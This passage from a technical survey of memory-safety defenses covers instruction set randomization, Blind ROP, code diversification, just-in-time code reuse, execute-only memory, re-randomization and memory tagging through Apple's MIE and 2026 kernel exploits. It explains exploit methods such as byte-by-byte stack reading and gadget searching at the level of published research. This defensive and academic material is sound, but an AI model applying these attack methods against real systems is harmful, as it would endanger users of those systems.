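Another remedy is to prevent the attacker from confirming fragments of the key. XOR makes fragments easy to confirm because an encoded byte and its decoded value together reveal the key byte. A modern block cipher such as AES, which encrypts 16 bytes as a unit, does not have this weakness. Hu and colleagues built a version of ISR with AES, but decrypting AES-encrypted instructions in software was slow. The attack is also harder on processors whose instructions are all 32 bits long, because the smallest possible probe is four bytes.

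Combining ISR with address randomization also helps, provided the attacker can't test the two separately. A wrong address and a wrong key byte both cause a crash, so the attacker can't tell which guess was wrong. Evans and colleagues calculate that 24 bits of address randomization would turn each 8-bit search into a 32-bit one.

### Blind return-oriented programming

Nine years later, in *Hacking Blind*, Bittau, Belay and colleagues (2014) used the same method against 64-bit servers, this time without injecting code. They called the attack Blind ROP, after return-oriented programming. It needs a stack buffer overflow and a service that restarts after a crash with its memory layout unchanged, as a forking server does.

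The first step is stack reading, which the security company NCC Group describes as guessing each byte of a stored value in turn. The attacker sends an overflow just long enough to replace one byte beyond the buffer. The server keeps running if the new byte equals the old one, but the process usually crashes if it differs. After at most 256 tries, the attacker knows that byte and extends the overflow by one byte to guess the next.

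Stack reading can reveal both the return address and the stack canary, a random value that many programs place in front of the return address and check before returning. An eight-byte canary has up to 64 bits of entropy, but an attacker can read it in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses. The 28 random bits in a 64-bit Linux address fill three bytes and half of another, so the attacker needs at most 3 × 256 + 16 = 784 guesses, instead of up to 268 million to guess all the bits at once.

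Blind ROP doesn't require a copy of the program. The attacker tries addresses and watches how the server reacts, which reveals enough gadgets to make the server send its program code over the network. The attacker can then study that code and build an ordinary exploit. Giving each server a different version of the program therefore doesn't prevent the attack if the server keeps the same version through thousands of crashes.

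Re-randomizing the layout after every crash would make stack reading nearly as hard as guessing the whole address at once, because each wrong guess would invalidate the bytes the attacker had already confirmed.

### Why ISR faded and what Polyglot changed

Changing the key would not have let ISR stop attacks that inject no code. The processor correctly decodes the program's own instructions even when an attacker directs it to them, so a code reuse attack needs their addresses but not the key. Barrantes and colleagues explicitly excluded such attacks from those RISE was meant to stop. Kc and colleagues proposed dealing with them by also randomizing each function's position in memory.

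That left ISR as an alternative to W^X, which defends against injected code with much less overhead. In *Reviving Instruction Set Randomization*, Sinha, Kemerlis and Sethumadhavan (2017) argued that ISR was no more effective than existing defenses even against code injection, because an attacker who could get around W^X could also get around ISR. Most earlier versions of ISR were slow, and several used more memory because each program needed its own copy of shared libraries.

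Sinha and colleagues used ISR for a different purpose, to stop attackers from reading a program's code. By then, attackers could defeat rearranged programs by reading the code in memory and picking out gadgets during the attack. To prevent this, the program must differ from the attacker's copy and its code must be unreadable. Their system, Polyglot, combines binary diversification, which reorders or rewrites the code inside a program, with encryption in the processor.

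Polyglot encrypts each page of code with AES under its own key. The processor decrypts instructions only as it moves them into its instruction cache, a small store of code it is about to run. A program that reads the page as data gets the encrypted bytes. Polyglot also encrypts the page keys so that only the intended processor can recover them, which protects the code even if someone steals the program file.

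AES was too slow for earlier designs because the processor had to wait for each decryption. Polyglot uses a mode of AES that computes a mask from the instruction's address and then XORs the mask with the encrypted code. The processor already has the address, so it can compute the mask while it fetches the code from memory.

Sinha and colleagues built Polyglot on a programmable chip running Linux. Encryption alone slowed standard benchmarks by 4.6 percent on average, but one, a compiler, ran 24.9 percent slower. The modified processor used about three and a half times as much of the chip's logic as the original. They had not optimized the circuits, but the increase is still large for a processor maker to accept.

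The security test used a Linux kernel exploit that relied on gadgets at known addresses. Rearranging the kernel's code stopped it. The exploit succeeded after it was given a way to read the rearranged code and find the gadgets again, but it failed when encryption was turned on. Unlike the early tests of RISE, this test included an attack designed to get past part of the defense, though only one.

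They also argued, but did not test, that Polyglot stops Blind ROP, because an attacker who makes the server send out its code receives only encrypted bytes. Polyglot doesn't encrypt data, so stack reading could still reveal return addresses and other pointers. An attacker who obtains the address of a whole function can call it without reading any instructions, as in the return-to-libc attacks that ISR could not stop in 2003.

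## Binary diversification and attacks that read the layout first

One leaked address defeats ordinary ASLR, no matter how many random bits it uses, because everything in a module (a program file or a library) moves by the same amount. Suppose that in the attacker's own copy of a library, function A starts at byte 5,000 and a useful gadget is at byte 90,000. If the victim's program leaks the address of A, the attacker subtracts 5,000 to find the start of the library and adds 90,000 to find the gadget.

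Running programs contain many suitable addresses. In 2020, Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues counted pointers into the C library in 11 programs and found an average of 17 on the stack, compared with about one in the heap or the global data area (*Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*).

Binary diversification, also called fine-grained randomization, removes these fixed distances, so an attacker who learns one function's address learns little about where the others are. Several research groups published schemes of this kind in 2012. In 2013, another group showed that an attacker could get around them by reading the victim's code during the attack.

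### Ways to vary a program's code

Larsen and colleagues catalogue about twenty changes that leave a program's behavior the same. The main ones for stopping code reuse are:

- Permuting functions. The functions appear in a different order, but the code inside each one stays together.
- Permuting basic blocks. A basic block is a stretch of instructions that always run from first to last. Shuffling the blocks requires extra jumps to connect them in the right order.
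- Substituting instructions. For example, subtracting the negative of a number has the same result as adding the number.
- Swapping registers, the small storage slots inside the processor. It rarely matters to the program which slot holds a value, but it matters to an attacker whose gadget has to load a particular one.
- Inserting padding. Instructions that do nothing push all the later code to new addresses.

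On Intel processors, small changes can also destroy gadgets that compilation creates by accident. Instructions vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one makes the processor read the same bytes as different instructions. *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity* (Homescu, Jackson and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two ordinary instructions, a store (bytes 89 11) and an addition (01 C3). If the processor starts at the second byte, it reads 11 01, a different kind of addition, and then C3, a return, which together form a gadget. Inserting a one-byte padding instruction between the two original instructions removes the gadget, because a processor starting at the same byte now reads 01 and C3 as part of a longer instruction.

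Homescu and colleagues built a compiler that inserts padding at random. They counted a gadget as surviving if it still did the same thing at the same position in the file. With padding before every instruction, less than 4 percent of gadgets survived, and less than 1 percent in all but two of the test programs. Padding half the instructions worked almost as well and slowed the programs by 5 percent on average, though one ran 23 percent slower.

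Entropy can be a misleading measure of protection. A compiler could create a huge number of possible layouts by inserting millions of padding instructions in front of a gadget, but an attacker who jumped to the gadget's old address might land in the padding and run through it into the gadget. Homescu and colleagues therefore also compared 30 variants of each program with one another. Some gadgets near the beginning and end of the file were in the same place in many variants, because the compiler had linked in standard startup and shutdown code without diversifying it. An attacker would look for these gadgets, so the average survival rate overstates the protection.

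### When to randomize, and what it costs

Developers can diversify a program when they compile it, or leave the job to the user's computer.

| When | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The compiler has the source code and can make almost any change | Each user needs a separate file, whose layout stays the same until the next update |
| Installation | Everyone downloads the same file, and old programs without source code can be included | The rewriting tool has to tell code from data, which no tool can always do correctly, and the changed file no longer matches its digital signature |
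| Loading | The file on disk and its signature stay intact, and each start can produce a new layout | Programs start more slowly and can't share one copy of a library in memory |

Building a separate copy of a program for each user is fairly cheap. Homescu and colleagues estimated that, at Amazon's April 2013 prices, a million different builds of the Firefox browser would cost about $7,000 on the cheapest type of machine. Storing them would take 38 terabytes and cost $103 a day. Users downloaded Firefox 4 more than seven million times in its first 24 hours, so a different build for each download would have cost around $50,000.

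Speed is a bigger obstacle. Larsen and colleagues cite an estimate that a defense has to slow programs by less than 5 to 10 percent to be widely adopted. Many schemes met that standard in their developers' tests. But when Ahmed and colleagues ran four of the tools on eight applications, they measured average slowdowns of 3 to 23 percent, compared with the 0.28 to 5 percent the developers had reported.

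Diversification also complicates maintenance. Software companies sort crash reports partly by the address of the instruction that failed, but the same bug appears at a different address in each diversified copy. If the files on disk differ, each copy also needs its own patch. One solution is to save the random seed that produced each copy, so that the developer can rebuild that copy and translate the addresses in the crash report. The developer then has to keep the seed secret, because an attacker who has it, the source code and the compiler can reproduce the victim's exact layout.

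Load-time shuffling also uses more memory, as several versions of ISR did. Programs normally share one copy of the C library, but each would need its own.

### Just-in-time code reuse

*Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (Snow, Monrose and colleagues, 2013) presented an attack that works out the layout on the victim's machine. The paper assumed stronger defenses than any common system had: W^X memory protection, a random address for every module, and an ideal diversification scheme that moved every instruction, shuffled functions and blocks, and swapped registers each time the program started.

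The attacker needed a bug that could repeatedly read memory at any chosen address, and a pointer to one piece of the program's code. A bug also had to let the attacker redirect the program at the end. Snow and colleagues considered these requirements realistic because existing exploits against ordinary ASLR needed almost the same things. The attack also needed somewhere to do its calculations, which a browser provides through JavaScript.

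The attack has five steps:

1. Read one page of code. Reading a random address would probably crash the program, since most of the address space is empty. But the operating system hands out memory in whole pages, so if one address in a page is in use, the rest of that page is safe to read.
2. Follow the calls. The script decodes the instructions on the page, finds calls and jumps to other pages, reads those pages and repeats the process. Calls into other libraries go through a table of addresses, which the script can read too.
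3. Find the system functions. The script searches for the typical instructions around calls to two Windows functions, one that loads a library and one that looks up a function by name. With these two, the attacker can reach any other Windows function.
4. Collect gadgets. The script sorts short instruction sequences by what they do, such as copying a value or writing to memory. For speed, it classifies each sequence by its first instruction and then checks that the later ones don't spoil the result.
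5. Assemble the payload. The attacker has written the malicious program in advance in a simple language that contains no addresses. A small compiler inside the script translates it into a chain of the gadgets found on this machine, and the script redirects the browser to that chain.

Diversification can't remove the links that the script follows in the second step, because the program needs them to run.

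Snow and colleagues demonstrated the attack with a real flaw in Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7. The flaw let a web page overwrite the recorded length of a piece of text, after which JavaScript could read far beyond the end of the text. The attack opened the Windows calculator, a customary harmless demonstration, after 22.5 seconds. It needed only 50 pages of code to find enough gadgets. They also tested other targets, into which they had put flaws of their own:

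| Target | How the attack read memory | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 8 | Real flaw | 22.5 seconds |
| Internet Explorer 10 | Planted text-formatting bug | 15.4 seconds |
| Internet Explorer 10 | Planted function that returns one byte | 2.3 seconds |
| Test document reader with Chrome's JavaScript engine | Planted memory-reading bug | Just under 10 seconds |

Most of the difference comes from reading speed. The attack read 3.3 pages a second in Internet Explorer 8 and 84 a second in the fastest browser test.

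These timings come from programs that were not diversified. Snow and colleagues tried to diversify several applications with a research tool called ORP, but the resulting programs crashed. They could therefore test only the gadget search, using saved memory that contained 52 libraries randomized by ORP. The search found slightly more gadgets than in the original libraries, because the changes had accidentally created new ones. This is good evidence that changing instructions doesn't stop the search. The evidence for the whole attack is weaker, since the third step relied on fixed patterns and would fail if a diversification tool rewrote the code around every call. The team suggested more flexible matching, like that in antivirus programs, but did not build it.

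Defenders who relied on diversification had assumed that an attacker must choose gadgets in advance, from another copy of the program. Snow and colleagues instead chose them at run time, from the victim's copy. More variants or more thorough shuffling would not help against this attack, because the attacker reads the layout instead of guessing it. The team acknowledged that re-randomizing the layout before the attack finished would stop it, but expected this to be too slow in practice.

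### How many gadgets are left

Ahmed and colleagues measured what an attacker who searches this way can still find after diversification. They used 20 Linux applications, including six browsers, and 25 libraries. Four of their tools randomize the code once, at different levels of detail, and a fifth keeps moving it while the program runs. None of the four worked on every program, so the results for each cover 12 to 17 applications and 13 to 21 libraries, averaged over 100 runs.

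They counted "minimum footprint" gadgets, which work without side effects, separately from "extended footprint" gadgets, which may also change something the attacker wanted to keep. The table lists these as clean and messy, and shows how much each tool reduced their numbers.

| What the tool randomizes | Clean, applications | Messy, applications | Clean, libraries | Messy, libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
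| Individual instructions (Zipr) | 80% | 83% | 81% | 92% |
| Functions and basic blocks (CCR) | 20% | 45% | 21% | 37% |
| Functions and registers (Multicompiler) | 18% | 42% | 44% | 44% |
| Functions only (Selfrando) | 28% | 37% | 47% | 44% |

Only instruction-level randomization came close to removing the gadgets an attacker needs. It eliminated nearly all the clean gadgets for arithmetic and for reading or writing memory, so the remaining clean ones could no longer express every computation. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that it thwarts current gadget-finding techniques. But their results show that the messy gadgets could still express every computation, so an attacker with a better compiler might be able to use those instead. In the nginx web server, instruction-level randomization left 26 clean gadgets and 788 messy ones.

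The reductions may also overstate the defense's effect. Ahmed and colleagues counted gadgets in the original programs with an ordinary scanner, but for the randomized ones they used a tool that follows calls from page to page. Some of the missing gadgets may therefore be in code that the second tool did not reach. That could help explain why shuffling whole functions appeared to remove so many gadgets, even though it leaves the code inside the functions intact. Ahmed and colleagues also left out gadgets that start in the middle of an instruction. And none of the four tools could randomize glibc, the C library that most Linux programs use, so an attacker might find many gadgets there.

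For six server programs, Ahmed and colleagues started the search from a random pointer in each page of the main program's code. Every search of a given program found the same number of gadgets, because a program's code is so well connected that any part of it leads to the rest. In nginx with its functions shuffled, all 121 starting points led to 222 clean gadgets and 5,277 messy ones. The starting point did affect how long it took to collect a full set, which ranged from 2.2 to 5.8 seconds across the applications and browsers they timed.

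Snow and colleagues found more variation in Internet Explorer, where 78 percent of the starting pages led to a working payload. They attributed the differences partly to data mixed in with the code, which leaves fewer calls for the search to follow. Even so, a defender who hides most code pointers gains little if the attacker can leak one that is still exposed.

### Attackers without a leak

Diversification is much more useful against attackers who can't read the victim's memory. Homescu and colleagues argue that it makes mass attacks uneconomical, though attacks on a particular copy remain possible. In the largest program they tested, about one gadget in 300 survived at the best padding setting. If an attack needs three gadgets and each survives independently, it will work on about one copy in 27 million. Attackers can improve these odds by choosing gadgets that survive in many variants,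 but an exploit built from one copy would still fail on most of the others.

Diversification can also slow down attackers who learn about a flaw from its patch. These attackers compare a program before and after an update to find the code that changed, then attack users who haven't updated yet. If the developer diversifies each release, thousands of meaningless changes hide the important one. Larsen and colleagues also describe a proposal to put traps in diversified code. Normal execution jumps over them, but an attacker guessing addresses will eventually hit one and set off an alarm.

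Many leaks also reveal less than the one Snow and colleagues assumed. Conti, Crane and colleagues (2016) observed in *Selfrando* that attackers can often read only the heap near the object with the bug. Their tool, Selfrando, shuffles the functions of the Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for anonymous browsing, when it loads. In 2013 the FBI used a known Firefox flaw to identify Tor users who had not updated their browsers. Conti and colleagues said Selfrando would have stopped that exploit, which was not written with shuffling in mind.

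Conti and colleagues also looked for a way around Selfrando in the browser's main library, which has 242,873 functions. A typical exploit needs one gadget that moves the stack to data the attacker controls and another that makes a system call. They found 10 of the first kind and 76 of the second, but concluded that an attacker who could read only the heap would not find a pointer to any of the functions containing them. An attacker without a leak would have to guess about 26 bits for each function. Shuffling added about a third of a second to the browser's startup time and, with the JavaScript compiler turned off, slowed JavaScript by 2 percent. The team excluded just-in-time code reuse from the attacks Selfrando was meant to stop, saying it had appeared only in academic work.

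The Tor Project put Selfrando into experimental builds, and Koppen (2017), in *Bug 20683*, added it to the browser's alpha versions for 64-bit Linux. Two years later Koppen, a co-author of the Selfrando paper, proposed removing it in *Remove Selfrando from our build system*, posted as gk (2019). Koppen's reasons were that bypassing it was "not much more work for a browser attacker", that it didn't run on every platform, and that it kept causing trouble when the developers updated their compilers. Removing it seems reasonable for a browser, where attackers can run the search in JavaScript.

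OpenBSD, an operating system that emphasizes security, went further and since 2016 has rearranged its C library at every boot. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Libc symbols randomization*, this stops attacks that rely on a single leaked pointer but not those that can read arbitrary memory. In 2017 OpenBSD began doing the same for its kernel, the core of the operating system. After each boot, it assembles the kernel for the next boot from the same compiled parts in a random order, which takes less than a second on a fast machine. The kernel still loads at the same address, but the distances inside it change, so attackers will "need better info leaks", according to OpenBSD's announcement. The method conflicts with trusted boot, which only starts a kernel with a valid signature. The computer would have to sign a new kernel every time, which would largely defeat the purpose, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's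 *KARL (Kernel Address Randomized Link)*.

Linux developers have worked on a similar feature that shuffles the kernel's functions at boot. Lobakin and Accardi (2022) submitted the tenth version of the patches in *Function Granular KASLR* and said they added only about a second to boot time. An earlier Phoronix test, *Benchmarking The Performance Overhead To Linux's Proposed FGKASLR Security Feature*, measured a slowdown of about 4 percent on top of ordinary kernel randomization. The patches were still not part of Linux in October 2023. Kernel developer H. Peter Anvin, in the mailing list thread *x86/head/64* (2023), urged others to work on them because they avoid the "one leak and it's over" problem.

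## Unreadable code, re-randomization and memory tagging as answers to leaks

Just-in-time code reuse works because W^X stops attackers from writing to a program's code but not from reading it. Defenders have tried making the code unreadable, changing the layout before an attacker can use a leak, and checking each memory access against a random tag. A useful test of these defenses is to ask how much protection would remain if the attacker knew every random value.

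### Execute-only memory and decoy pointers

A program has to run its code but rarely needs to read it as data. Execute-only memory lets the processor run the instructions on a page but crashes a program that tries to read them. Modern operating systems on Intel-type processors could not set this up until late 2008, when Intel added a second layer of page permissions for virtual machines that controls reading and executing separately.

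*Readactor* (Crane, Liebchen and colleagues, 2015) used this layer to protect ordinary programs. Its compiler also moved data out of the code pages, because a program that kept constants among its instructions would crash when it read them.

Making code unreadable isn't enough if the attacker can read pointers to it. The stack and heap contain many function pointers and return addresses, which the program must be able to read. If a scheme only shuffles whole functions, a pointer to a known function reveals the location of every gadget inside it. Some earlier schemes hid the links between code pages but left the pages readable. To show the weakness of this approach, Crane and colleagues collected function pointers from the data of Internet Explorer 8. They found 144 pointers, which led to 74 pages of code, enough for a just-in-time attack.

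Moving every instruction separately would prevent a leaked pointer from revealing anything about the instructions around it. But it would also slow programs down, because processors work faster when instructions that run together are stored together. Readactor instead shuffles functions, swaps registers and hides code pointers behind trampolines, which are decoy locations that pass execution on to the real location.

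Suppose a function is at address 7,000 and its trampoline is at 52,000. The heap contains only 52,000, so a call goes to the trampoline, which jumps to 7,000. The trampolines are unreadable too, and their order is unrelated to that of the functions, so an attacker who reads 52,000 learns nothing about where the function is. Readactor hides return addresses in a similar way.

Readactor slowed compute-intensive benchmarks by 6.4 percent on average. It could protect the whole Chromium browser, including the code its JavaScript compiler generates at runtime. The prototype did not yet hide the pointers that C++ programs use for error handling, and Crane and colleagues excluded side channels from their threat model.

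The ban on reading code is a rule that holds even against an attacker who has the program's source code and knows exactly how Readactor works. But the rule exists to protect a secret, the code layout, and an attacker who learned that layout another way could run an ordinary chain of gadgets.

### Reusing a pointer without knowing where it leads

Rudd, Skowyra and colleagues (2017), in *Address-Oblivious Code Reuse*, showed that an attacker may not need to know the layout. They tested their attacks on Readactor, and six of Readactor's eight authors were among the new paper's twelve.

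A trampoline hides where a function is, but calling the trampoline still runs the function. An attacker who knows which trampoline leads to which function can copy that trampoline's address over a function pointer the program is about to call.

To find out which is which, the attacker runs an unprotected copy of the program and notes which function pointers appear at which places in its data. The attacker then reads the same places in the victim's memory. The pointers there hold different addresses, but each one leads to the same function as its counterpart in the copy.

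Memory changes so quickly that an attacker may read it at the wrong moment. Rudd and colleagues got around this in the Nginx web server by changing a lock variable to make one of its threads wait just after a system call. They requested a file with a unique name and looked for that name on the frozen thread's stack. On average, they found the pointer to the file-opening function after inspecting fewer than 50 frozen calls. Freezing the thread made this easier but wasn't essential. About 12 of 2,500 snapshots of a running server, taken over 10 seconds, caught it at the right moment, and an attacker could repeat the reading to confirm the result.

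A useful attack usually has to call several functions in a row. Nginx has a loop that takes tasks from a queue and calls the function listed in each one, so an attacker who can write to memory can add forged tasks. The attack reuses whole functions instead of gadgets, and it works even if the code has been shuffled.

Rudd and colleagues built two attacks on Nginx and one on Apache, assuming memory bugs similar to real ones in those servers. All three took control while Readactor was fully active. One of the attacks also made Nginx write a memory page of its unreadable code to a public web page. It did this through a file mode in which the disk hardware copies data directly from memory, bypassing the processor's page permissions. The attacker could then download the code and use gadgets again.

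Closing the disk loophole would make code unreadable again, but attackers could still reuse pointers, because a working program has to be able to read them. *Hide and Seek*, which also describes three attacks on execute-only schemes, tested a countermeasure that raised average overhead from 6.4 to 9.7 percent.

Berlakovich and Brunthaler (2023), in *R2C*, argued that the attack shows only that diversifying code without diversifying data "is a dead end", not that diversification has a fundamental limit. R2C randomizes the arrangement of the data too, so pointers are no longer in predictable places and the attacker can't match them against another copy. This closes the gap Rudd and colleagues found, but the defense now also depends on keeping the data's arrangement secret. R2C also uses booby-trapped pointers, decoys meant to expose an attacker who uses them, and it slowed benchmarks by 6.6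 to 8.5 percent. Sadeghi (2017), in *Moving Targets vs. Moving Adversaries*, predicted that "the arms race will continue". Sadeghi had worked on both Readactor and the attack on it.

### Changing the layout at the right time

The other response to a leak is to make the leaked information useless. *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) sets out three conditions for this. It uses D for the parts of a system that move and S for the parts that stay fixed.

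- **Coverage:** The fixed parts are not enough for an attack and reveal nothing about the moving parts. The second half of this condition is I(D;S) = 0, where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another.
- **Unpredictability:** The entropy H(D) is large enough that guessing is hopeless.
- **Timeliness:** The system moves after the attacker observes it and before the attacker can act. If the last observation is at time t₀ and the attack takes time T, then I(D at t₀ + T; D at τ) = 0 for every time τ up to t₀. Everything the attacker learned earlier is worthless when the attack arrives.

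ASLR as deployed in 2014 had problems with all three. Many Linux programs still loaded their main code at a fixed address because developers had not compiled it to be movable. On 64-bit Linux, library addresses had 28 random bits but heap addresses had only 13. The system chose the layout when a program started, but leaks happen while it runs. Hobson and colleagues considered poor timeliness the greatest flaw in existing moving target defenses.

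Readactor randomized the code thoroughly but left the pointers in the same places in the program's data, which was all Rudd and colleagues needed to attack it.

Moving faster often helps, but the timing of each move relative to the attacker's actions also matters. An attacker who only watches triggers no alarm, so the defender can't wait for one. Hobson and colleagues recommended tying each move to events in the system that could give an attacker new information.

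The same five researchers published a system built on this principle, TASR (timely address space randomization), in 2015. It re-randomizes a program's layout when the program exchanges data with the outside. A remote attacker can learn a leaked address only from the program's output, and must then send the exploit as input. If the layout changes between the two, the exploit fails however fast the attacker is.

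This protection can fail if the attacker's code is already running inside the program. A malicious script in a browser could read an address and use it at once, with no exchange in between to trigger re-randomization. The overhead also depends on how often the program communicates, so it is higher for a busy server than for a program that mostly calculates.

Shuffler instead re-randomizes at timed intervals, using a separate thread to move all the program's functions while the rest of the program runs. Unlike the four one-time tools that Ahmed and colleagues tested, it can also move the functions of glibc. In nginx, a single shuffle reduced the number of clean gadgets by only 24 percent and messy ones by 3 percent, so Shuffler's protection depends on moving the code repeatedly.

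The benefit of re-randomizing at fixed intervals depends on how quickly the attacker uses the leak. If a leak happens at a random moment in an interval of length P between re-randomizations, and the exploit arrives a time d later, the layout is still the same with probability 1 − d/P, or zero if d is longer than P. The table combines this formula with the average slowdowns that Ahmed and colleagues measured for Shuffler on eight applications. It assumes that nothing else hides the leaked address.

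| New layout every | Average slowdown | Leak still valid after 20 milliseconds | Leak still valid after 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3% | 98% | 0% |
| 100 milliseconds | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| 10 milliseconds | 12% | 0% | 0% |

A delay of 20 milliseconds is realistic for an attacker on a nearby network who needs only the leaked address. An attacker who has to search the code for gadgets needs much longer.

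### How long an attacker needs to find gadgets

Ahmed and colleagues used the time this search takes to calculate how often a program should change its layout. They ran just-in-time searches on 17 programs whose functions had been shuffled, and timed how long each took to find every type of gadget in a set. The fastest search for any program gives an upper bound on the interval between layout changes, since changing the layout sooner would interrupt even that search.

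The bound was 1.5 seconds for the ten gadget types most common in a sample of real exploits, and 2.2 seconds for a set that can express any computation. The bound was highest, at 3.5 seconds, for a specialized set built mainly from instructions that move data. The average search took between 3.5 and 5.3 seconds, depending on the set.

The search started with a pointer the attacker had already leaked and ran as native code on the same machine. An attacker using JavaScript or reading memory over a network would be slower, so the bound is conservative. Results also vary with the hardware, so Ahmed and colleagues advise defenders to repeat the measurement on their own machines.

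In other ways the bound overstates how much time the defender has. Reading memory took only about 15 percent of the search time, and analyzing the contents took the rest. In the 1.5-second case, an attacker who made the analysis almost instantaneous would need only about 0.2 seconds. Much of the time also went into finding the rarest gadgets. Within 0.7 seconds, the search of the netsurf browser had found 8 of the 11 gadget types needed to perform any computation, but it found no new types until after three seconds. An attacker who didn't need the rare types would finish well before the bound.

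Re-randomizing every second satisfies the bound and adds only 3 percent overhead, but a single leaked address would still almost always work 20 milliseconds later. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who needs just one function and already has its address, or to the pointer reuse of Rudd and colleagues, which doesn't require searching for gadgets. Rudd and colleagues did not examine defenses that re-randomize while a program runs.

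Ahmed and colleagues also excluded side channels, which can reveal a layout without printing any memory. Okhravi and colleagues describe a loop that counts up to a number stored in memory. If a bug lets the attacker choose which address the number comes from, a slower response means a larger value there. On an Apache server, the total delay over 100 page requests matched the bytes stored in memory. With one such value, an attacker could narrow down 45 percent of the functions in the C library to ten or fewer candidates.

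Another method uses the server's success and error messages to reveal only whether a byte is zero. The locations of four zero bytes in the library were enough to identify 38 percent of its functions exactly.

Okhravi and colleagues concluded that randomized systems need to re-randomize periodically. Re-randomizing at every exchange would spoil the Apache measurement, because the timing of each request would probably depend on a different byte. Execute-only memory would also help, because both methods depend on the program reading its own code as data.

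Re-randomization still depends on keeping the current layout secret, but a leaked layout helps an attacker only until the next re-randomization. Until then, the attacker faces no further obstacle.

### Memory tags and the one-in-16 chance

Memory tagging tries to catch the memory errors that make these attacks possible, which hiding or moving code leaves in place. In Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), whose specification dates from 2019, each allocation (a piece of memory that a program requests) gets a 4-bit tag. The pointer to it carries the same tag in its upper bits, which don't affect the address. At each access, the processor compares the two tags, and the program crashes if they differ.

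Four bits allow 16 tags. If the tags are random and the attacker doesn't know them, a pointer used on the wrong memory has a matching tag with probability 1/16. Otherwise, the processor catches the mismatch. An exploit that needs three independent accesses of this kind to go uncaught would succeed on average once in 4,096 (16³) attempts.

These odds offer little protection when the attacker can keep trying. If a program restarts with new tags after each crash, the chance of at least one success in x attempts is 1 − (15/16)^x, which exceeds one half after 11 attempts and reaches 90 percent after 36. At the Apache attack's rate of 150 guesses a second, 36 attempts would take about a quarter of a second. But an attacker targeting one person's phone may get only one or two attempts, and each failure leaves a crash record that could expose the bug.

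An allocator, the part of the system that hands out memory, can also provide protection that doesn't depend on chance by always giving neighboring allocations different tags. An overflow from one into the next then fails every time, even if the attacker knows both tags, because the program's own pointer still carries the tag of the first allocation.

Keeping the tags secret matters when a bug lets the attacker skip the neighboring allocation and write farther away. About one in 16 of the other allocations has the same tag as the pointer, and an attacker who knows the tags can aim at one of those, which raises the chance of passing the tag check from 6.25 percent to 100 percent. Secrecy also matters when a program reuses memory it has released, because an attacker who can see the tags may be able to wait until the memory gets its old tag again.

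In 2024, TikTag showed that attackers could learn the tags without causing a crash. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work still affects how long later operations take. On Google's Pixel phones, this effect differed depending on whether the tags matched in a check made during the discarded work, so an attacker could test a guessed tag by timing later operations. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* cites TikTag and a similar study, StickyTags, as evidence that attackers could bypass MTE in the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel on these phones.

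### How Apple protects the tags

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It is always on in the kernel and in more than 70 system processes. Apple had worked on it for five years and decided early on that the original MTE was not a good enough defense.

One problem was a mode in which the processor reports a mismatch only after a delay, giving the attacker time to act. MIE always checks immediately. MTE also didn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker with a bug in tagged memory could target that memory instead. Apple worked with Arm on an enhanced version, published in 2022, that prevents this.

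MIE uses tags only where protection with less overhead is insufficient. Apple's allocators first sort memory by the type of data it will hold and keep different types on separate pages, which makes it hard to use an error in data of one type to corrupt data of another. A page on an iPhone is 16 kilobytes, so many small allocations of the same type share a page, and MIE uses tags to separate them.

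Apple says plainly that both the allocators and the tags rely on confidentiality, and it built several protections against leaks:

- Tag values can't affect what the processor does when it runs instructions early, so the timing differences behind TikTag don't arise.
- The system frequently reseeds the random number generator that chooses the tags, so that attackers can't predict the next ones.
- A separate monitor protects the stored tags even if an attacker has compromised the kernel.
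- Another measure limits Spectre variant 1, an attack that uses wrong predictions at branches in the code to leak data. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable code sequences to reach an exploitability rate above 95 percent.

Memory tagging cannot detect an overflow from one field of a record into the next, because all the data inside one allocation has the same tag. Apple describes such bugs as extremely rare and says that even fewer would support a complete attack.

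Apple's own attack team tested the design from 2020 to 2025. It tried to rebuild exploit chains from real spyware to work against MIE, then tried newer bugs that seemed most likely to survive. It could not restore any of the chains, even with new bugs. Because the team adapted its attacks to the defense, this was a much better test than running old exploits unchanged. But the attackers worked for the company that built the defense, and they could test only the bugs and methods they had thought of.

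### The exploits of 2026

In May 2026, the security company Calif announced the first public macOS kernel exploit to work on Apple's M5 processor with MIE turned on. The exploit gave an ordinary user account full administrator rights. Bruce Dang found the bugs on April 25, and the team had a working exploit by May 1. Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit, but Calif said getting past MIE required human expertise.

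The exploit used two bugs and was data-only, meaning it changed the kernel's data without redirecting its code. Such an attack needs no gadgets, so hiding or moving the code would not have stopped it. Calif withheld the technical details until Apple had fixed the bugs in macOS 26.6. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) then described the bugs in July, before a full presentation planned for August.

An attacker can sometimes corrupt data without discovering the secret tags, by misusing a trusted function. ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026), an independent analysis of a related kernel bug that Apple had already patched, explains how. Some kernel functions are allowed to change protected records and hold the correct tag for them. If an attacker can make such a function write to the wrong record, the tags match and the check passes. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, and longer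 or better-hidden tags would not prevent it.

Apple's tests covered attack chains that begin outside the device, so Calif's result doesn't refute them. Calif's exploit needed a program already running on the Mac, so it was only the last stage of an attack. Still, Apple had said that MIE would make exploits much more expensive to develop, and a small team built a working one less than a week after finding the bugs.

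In October, WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reported the next demonstration, an untethered jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro that Calif had shown at the Hexacon conference in Paris. A jailbreak removes Apple's restrictions on a device, and an untethered one keeps working after a restart without help from a computer. Nobody had shown one for current Apple hardware since iOS 9, released in 2015. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that Apple released a new version of iOS in response to an iPhone jailbreak that got past MIE.

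## Kernel address randomization against timing leaks and AI-written exploits

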